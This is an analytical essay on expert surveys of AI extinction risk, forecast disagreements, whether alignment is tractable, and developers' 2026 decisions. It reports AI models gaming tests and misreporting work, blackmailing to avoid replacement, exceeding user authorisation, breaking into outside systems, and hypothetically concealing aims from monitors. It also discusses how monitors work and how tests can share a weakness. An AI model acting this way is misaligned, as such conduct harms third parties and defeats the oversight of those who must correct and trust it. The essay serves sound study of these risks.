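The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and a minority who gave very high figures raised the mean to 18%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The question covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, as well as extinction, though news reports often describe the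 result as a 10% chance that everyone dies. A researcher who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still answer 10% because they fear gradual disempowerment.

The median was only 5% in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Opinion has probably moved less than the doubling to 10% suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents switch between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round already gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

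Most researchers think both good and bad outcomes are possible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round of a survey in which researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (They add up to 80% because each is a separate median.) In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

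A newer survey of 103 researchers, conducted by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, had similar results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be fairly or very good, 19.4% somewhat bad and 9.7% extremely bad. With so few respondents, these figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

Researchers worry more about misinformation and misuse than about AI takeover. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70% were as concerned about dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality, compared with 46% for powerful AI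 with badly chosen goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher who worries more about deepfakes may still think that a disaster has a 10% chance.

Among researchers, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, up from 47% in 2016 and 68% in a later survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But the 2021 survey described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operators intend. A researcher could want more of that without worrying about catastrophe, so the 68% overstates support for focused safety work. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose faster than today, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

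### When advanced AI might arrive

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without serious disruption. Respondents as a group gave this a 50% chance by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. It should not be later at all, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. AI Impacts does not have a full explanation. Perhaps people picture nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation", and something more abstract when asked about "every task". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the earlier date gets far more publicity.

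*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The institute counted AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

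The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. Putting the two median answers together gives a chance of AGI by 2050 of roughly

80% × 50% = 40%

so the year by which AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050.

People who follow AI forecasting as a hobby or a job tend to expect advanced AI sooner. In an earlier forecasting survey that was open to anyone, the median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to a review in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

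| Who answered | When they answered | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI does all AI research | End of 2028 |
| Volunteers in the forecasting survey | Early 2025 | AI beats people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
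| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation could be automated | 2098 |

Different definitions explain some of this seventy-year range, since AI could do all AI research years before it could do everything else. But they cannot explain all of it, because the volunteers and the institute's experts were asked about fairly similar abilities and gave dates twenty years apart.

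### Sceptics and worried experts in debate

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that tested whether people's forecasts would converge after they heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other risks, to make forecasts, explain them and try to persuade one another over several months. Both groups' forecasts changed little. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

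The institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), eleven worried experts gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For eight weeks they read, talked and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Again, neither group's estimates moved much towards the other's.

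One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The two sides mostly agreed about the next few years, though the sceptics expected slower change after that and thought people would respond in time.

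The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore accept that AI could eventually go very badly, but they expect people to have much longer to prepare than the worried group does.

### Where the arguments diverge

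In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the dispute by using language models to break down interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. The premises could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and recorded the premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a "root" if it did not follow from another one.

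The table compares how often each kind of premise was a root of disagreement with how often it would have been if speakers disagreed about everything equally.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, is typical. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually to modify itself, and says that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. They disagree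 mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, which are also the main points on which MIRI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

More generally, the pessimists argued that AI is a process whose results its makers cannot foresee. The optimists argued that people design AI and need not give it the drives that evolution gave animals. Researchers can investigate this disagreement by studying how training affects a system's aims. This is encouraging, because more evidence would hardly help if the dispute were mainly about values.

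Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, though, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they examined, but they were checking that the arguments came from the transcripts, which is easier than deciding which disagreement is fundamental. Speakers also left many value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues respond that the Forecasting Research Institute's long debates, which gave participants ample opportunity to reveal unstated values, led to the same conclusion.

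### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, the institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster predicted 2035 and the median specialist predicted 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The institute later checked four such AI questions and found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. It has since said that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

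The volunteers with short timelines did better on this measure. According to the AI Futures Project, their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. They also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This gives some reason to take their 2030 date seriously, but they had forecast only a year ahead, and good test scores do not mean that AI can do a whole job.

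*AI 2027* made the opposite error. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of its qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario has Agent-4 arriving in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take

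29 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 45 months

which puts it around the end of 2028. This assumes the pace stays the same, whereas the scenario depends on progress accelerating as AI takes over research.

A grade of 65% sounds much better than the hundredfold error that Naam found in the scenario's task lengths, partly because the grade describes the pace of progress and Naam's figure describes the result. Small errors in an exponential growth rate compound into large errors in the result. If a scenario predicts a 10,000-fold increase and growth proceeds at 65% of that exponential pace, the actual increase is 10,000^0.65, or about 400-fold, so the scenario is wrong by a factor of 25. The two assessments also used different measures and covered different periods, and the project graded its own work.

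The project's forecasts have moved in both directions since. Early in 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that the team had pushed back its date for AI that can program on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s. In July Kokotajlo said that the length of tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* had predicted, although METR's tests had become too easy to confirm this. By November the team had changed its mind again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its latest update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A date that moves by several years and back within twelve months is too unsteady to plan around, even though forecasts should change with the evidence.

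None of this is much evidence about who is right on extinction. The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The fact that everyone is still alive doesn't help to decide which group is right either. If the worried group's 20% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it would be about 0.3% a year. The group would then have put the chance of people surviving the first three years above 99%, and the sceptics' figure would have been almost the same.

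### Who answers, and what they are asked

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but people with different opinions may still have replied at different rates. The survey may also include too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less. Their staff see the newest systems first and have the most to gain from selling them. The answers were nearly two years old when the results were published, and they predate all the incidents of 2026.

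In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The videos show that serious people inside the companies hold such views, but they don't show how many do.

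Small differences in wording can change the answer. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. When AI Impacts asked a different group about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its answer should be lower. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

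The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in 2025, when it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this misreported the question, and the institute restated the result. It had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, which is different from asking how likely that scenario was. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the answer would be 23%, but nobody would expect a majority to choose it.

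Time limits can also change when estimates are repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

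*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from what people have written, including articles about these surveys, so their agreement with the median researcher is more likely to reflect existing opinions than to be independent evidence for them.

Williams's condition matters most for anyone deciding whether to prepare. Most surveys ask for one probability and leave respondents to guess how much governments and companies will do. Suppose that two people both answer 10%. The first thinks the risk is 10% whatever anyone does. The second thinks it is 2% if governments act and 50% if they do not, and believes there are five chances in six that they will act:

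(5/6 × 2%) + (1/6 × 50%) = 10%

The first has no reason to prepare, while the second thinks preparation makes a difference of 48 percentage points, yet both would give the same answer in a survey. Kokotajlo's estimates show how large the gap can be in practice. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions but puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

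A survey can avoid this by stating the level of effort in the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, asked for the chance of catastrophe if efforts continue as usual. Asking the same question about a much larger effort would give an estimate of how much difference experts think preparation would make, which existing surveys lack.

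## Whether AI would become safe without focused safety research

Alignment offers some direct evidence on how much preparation matters, because developers already have a commercial reason to work on it. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that invents court cases or deletes the wrong files, so companies train such faults away whether or not they worry about extinction. This ordinary effort might also make AI safe once it is powerful enough to take control from people, or it might leave dangerous faults that only focused safety research would find and fix.

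### Which faults the market corrects

Companies do correct faults that people notice. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) describes deception, flattery and cheating on tasks that were bad enough to make developers withdraw models. Frontier developers now exist in several countries, and Gleave, of the research group FAR.AI, thinks people are only as safe as the least safe model. Gleave wants safety methods that work so well that they become a competitive advantage, because companies will adopt such methods even if no law requires them.

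But customers may be satisfied long before a system is safe enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible but that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A millionfold cut would turn a 10% risk into one in ten million. An office assistant that made a serious mistake once in ten thousand tasks would probably still be worth buying, so Russell expects that reaching his standard will take regulation.

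The main dispute is whether AI systems will develop concealed faults at all, and whether the usual training would remove them without anyone having to find them. Almost everyone in this debate thinks developers can fix the faults they can see. Like MIRI, Kokotajlo worries in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* about a misaligned AI that conceals its aims until it no longer has to. Until then, its customers would be as happy and its test scores as good as those of an aligned system, so the developer couldn't tell from sales or complaints which kind it had.

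### The case that alignment is turning out to be manageable

In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in "AI is easy to control" that the usual training would remove secret plots from a network. Training adjusts all the numbers in a network to improve its performance, so they reasoned that if part of the network were used for a secret plot, training would reuse that part for the task. They added that parents and schools raise mostly decent people without seeing inside a child's brain, whereas developers can read and change every number in a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Their essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes and answers their main arguments in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

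Byrnes replies that learning does not always remove unused aims, since people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for language models but thinks they would not apply to an AI that worked more like a brain and kept learning on the job. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that having a model's numbers is very different from understanding them. *AI is easy to control* is also somewhat dated, because it was about models that mostly learned to imitate human text, and developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results.

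Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had expected that change to cause trouble. In early 2025 the new models cheated on programming tests and lied, and most would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being replaced. He wrote a worried internal memo that he says aged badly. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level as the best of them. His measure is automated auditing, in which one AI puts the model in a tempting situation and another judges what it does. Simple additions to the training data and rewards reduced blackmail and similar conduct to almost zero in Anthropic's tests.

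One worry is that the models had only learned to recognise tests. Leike's team found training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious that it was being tested, and removed it. The finished model was less suspicious and also behaved better, which is good evidence against the simplest form of this worry. It does not show what a model would do if it could also hide its suspicion.

Leike's results are also poor evidence that focused work is unnecessary, because people whose job was alignment produced them. He says the work has to continue, and that current methods will stop working when people can no longer understand what a model is doing. He wants people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the job, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

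Others are less worried. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models absorb human values from human writing, and that developers can recover from many failures because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He therefore thinks most of the danger would go away without that progress, but even a 5% chance of extinction is enormous.

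### The case that the hard part lies ahead

Evan Hubinger, who works at the same company as Leike, is also pleased with current models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably pick Claude. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that we can infer little about later systems from current ones. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, though, and that the evidence so far barely helps to distinguish the two cases.

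Today a person can read the record of what a model did, see what went wrong and correct it. Hubinger expects this to fail once models do things too complex for people to follow. Developers would then need some other assurance that a model behaves well for the right reasons. Leike agrees, and calls the present stage "easy mode".

In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways in which training might produce a model with bad aims, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to the initial training on text, 10–15% to later training that accidentally brings out a malicious character, and 20–25% to training on long projects in the real world. The initial training has looked harmless since then, so he has lowered that figure to 1–5%. If the three risks are independent and his other figures still stand, the overall risk was

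1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 32%

at the low end and about 43% at the high end. It is now about 29% to 39%. Almost two years of reassuring evidence took only about three points off the total, because most of his worry was about training that had scarcely begun.

Developers have already seen models take on malicious characters, but these were easy to catch because the models wrote down their bad intentions plainly. Hubinger thinks the models' blackmail was largely influenced by villains in stories about AI. A weak model can only imitate a brilliant schemer badly, so training doesn't reward it for trying. A stronger model might imitate one well enough to earn rewards, and would then be much better at hiding its intentions.

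He worries most about AI trained on long projects. If a developer trained an AI to run a business profitably for years, training would reward the resource gathering and self-preservation that Bostrom described, and would tend to produce a system with long-term goals of its own. Such a system would have a reason to act aligned while developers could still change it. It would then receive the same rewards as an honest system, so training would not improve its goals.

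Belrose and Pope expected training to break up a secret plan because the plan wastes capacity, while Hubinger expects the plan to survive because it does not reduce the system's reward. A small waste of capacity might matter in a small network but hardly at all in a very large one. Neither side could cite a system that had been through the training Hubinger describes.

### What developers' own agents did in 2026

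Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got into Australia's public health insurance system, a German programming forum, and a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. They also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

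Alignment researchers can disagree about these incidents, much as Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with MIRI. Optimists can say that the agents were only pursuing their assigned task, while Hubinger's side can say that these are again the failures that are easy to find. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Ryan Greenblatt and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, debated whether this sort of cheating would lead far more capable systems to attempt a takeover.

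The incidents weaken the case for relying on customers to make AI safe. Hugging Face and the Australian health system had not hired these agents, so they had no business to withdraw. The incidents also show the limits of good audit scores. GPT-5.2 had matched Anthropic's best model in the audits Leike described, yet later OpenAI models were breaking into outside systems within a year. The way agents work together may be part of the reason. Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. An audit of one model in conversation could easily miss this.

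In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It was also better at finishing difficult jobs. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

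Optimists can fairly say that the system worked, because OpenAI found the faults before release, judged the product unfit to sell, and planned to correct the faults with further training. But customers want agents that don't give up, and training for that may have helped to cause the problem, so commercial pressure can make a model less safe as well as safer. The model also misreported its actions clumsily enough for the tests to catch it. Further training might only teach it to hide such faults better, which is the danger MIRI warns of. According to Engadget, OpenAI itself says the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

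In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites much less reassuring 2026 figures from developers on particular faults. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29%. These figures don't contradict the low risk rating, because a model can cheat on a programming test without being able or inclined to cause a catastrophe.

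How reassuring a low rating is depends on how its writers combined the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that several tests can share one weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and that each of five tests would miss this one time in five. An aligned model passes them all. If the tests fail independently, the chance that a model with five passes is misaligned is

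(0.1 × 0.2⁵) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.004%

If all five fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can tell that it is in a test, five passes mean no more than one:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The second figure is about 600 times the first, although the test results are identical. The inputs are invented, but a real rating involves the same judgement about how far the tests overlap. Nobody can safely check that judgement by releasing a powerful model.

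### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence that developers could fix known faults cheaply comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested whether AI agents could do alignment training by themselves. The paper covered ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the model's scores and tried again.

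The agents could see scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault but not the test questions, and one further benchmark stayed completely hidden from them. They were not allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model. An evaluator rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The measure of success was

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

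A model that went from 40% honest answers to 91% would close 51 of the 60 percentage points between its starting score and 100%, or 85% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve.

Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. For each of the ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods kept their benefits in models up to 4.7 times larger, and the benefits nearly always held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. But when agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

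Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

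Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is less convincing than the one with small models, because Sonnet was trying to raise the same audit score that Chen and colleagues then reported, and because the early version had already had some alignment training.

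Monitors found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They caught it partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

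Leike and those who agree with him see the study as a step towards the AI researcher he hopes to build. It also supports the narrower claim that charities and governments would add little by paying to fix known faults. If companies can fix these faults this cheaply, they will probably do so for commercial reasons.

Hubinger's side can accept all of this, because the agents could only work on faults that somebody had already learned to measure. The paper's title reflects this limit with the word "well-characterized", but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits it. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only after days of work. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They also did not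 test whether their improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, the stage Hubinger fears.

Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment research depends on judgements that no benchmark can score, such as whether a result from a small model is good evidence about a superintelligence. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if it isn't trying to deceive them. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on training models for this kind of judgement, but he thinks researchers can find ways to measure much of the work. The study therefore provides strong evidence about visible faults but very little about hidden ones.

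### Whether safety research is really something else

Some critics doubt that safety research is separate from ordinary AI development. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Safety researchers did much to develop this method, which then helped turn language models into products people would pay for. On this view, funders of safety research can speed up the arrival of advanced AI while thinking they are making it safer.

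*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, quantified part of this objection by comparing many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general measure of each model's capability. On many of the benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore train a bigger model in the usual way and present the better score as progress on safety.

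This is a good objection to those benchmarks, but a weaker one to safety research as a whole. Ren and colleagues found other measures that did not improve with capability, and more capable models were more dangerous on measures of knowledge useful for making weapons. They recommended that safety researchers work on whatever capability alone does not improve. A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which became better at its tasks and less honest about them. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by comparing the same small model before and after a short period of training. Their check rejects methods that reduce capability but not methods that raise it, so it does not rule the problem out completely.

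The publicity objection is harder to dismiss when a company studies its own product, as Anthropic did in the automated-researcher study, which makes Claude look good. Because Anthropic has released the software the agents used, outsiders can repeat most of the study, except for the work on the early version of Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic has.

If alignment work that improves products pays for itself, funding for focused safety research should go to other safety problems. Aims that AI systems conceal are the obvious candidate, since customers won't ask for a fix to a fault nobody has noticed.

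### Results that would change minds

Researchers can test whether ordinary methods find hidden faults by planting some. One team would train a model to conceal an aim, and a second team would look for it without knowing what it was. The second team would start with the checks a company runs on any product, then use specialised methods such as examining the network's internal workings. If ordinary checks kept finding the aims as models became more capable, focused research would have much less to do. If only the specialised methods found them, customers' demands would not be enough to make AI safe. Aims that arise naturally might be harder to find than planted ones, so success with ordinary checks would be weaker evidence than failure.

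A second experiment would test the disagreement between Hubinger and the 2023 optimists. Researchers could train models on long simulated projects, such as running a company, and look for concealed goals that nobody had planted. Hubinger thinks such experiments are just becoming possible. If these goals repeatedly did not appear, he would have less reason for his largest worry. If they appeared and survived further training, Belrose and Pope's main argument would be wrong for the kind of AI that companies most want to build.

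Optimists would have to reconsider if ordinary use revealed that a model with excellent audit results had been pursuing a concealed aim. Years of good behavior would do much less to change Hubinger's mind, because a model with a concealed aim would also behave well until it had a chance to act on it.

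## Whether warnings, plans and rules have changed what developers do

A test that finds a dangerous fault in an AI system helps only if the developer acts on the result, which may mean delaying a valuable product. Developers faced this choice several times in 2026. The table lists their main decisions in date order, because a company that slows down just after a hacking incident may be reacting to it rather than following a plan.

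| When in 2026 | What the company decided | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on a new model | Its staff saw the model gaming its rewards |
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | No incident, but strong competition |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Its reviewers could not keep up with new tasks |
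| August | OpenAI delayed its Astra model and paused some training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra did very well on hacking tests |
| August | Anthropic paused some training and testing | Claude models entered outside computer systems |
| September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| October | Anthropic gave outside evaluators access like an employee's | The summer's incidents, and faster AI progress |

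### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability in advance and ties safeguards to them. A model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was the first frontier developer to slow work on its own model over such concerns.

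This is the year's best evidence that a rule written beforehand can change what a company does, because Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI got the test results less than four weeks after the attack, when it had strong reason to interpret them cautiously.

OpenAI revealed a larger slowdown on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. OpenAI had delayed releases before, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-4, but according to the mtslive newsletter's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, it had never paused training over safety.

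OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it covers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and they are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast agent can do a lot in an hour, but that would still be a much quicker response than in July, when OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to notice anything suspicious in its own systems.

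The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and announced that OpenAI would release it anyway, with limits on its use for hacking. In one test, models facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking nearby security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits this improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so the two-week pause probably explains little of it.

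OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied them to the research in which the attack began. Earlier preparation had produced useful safeguards, but OpenAI used them everywhere only after the incident.

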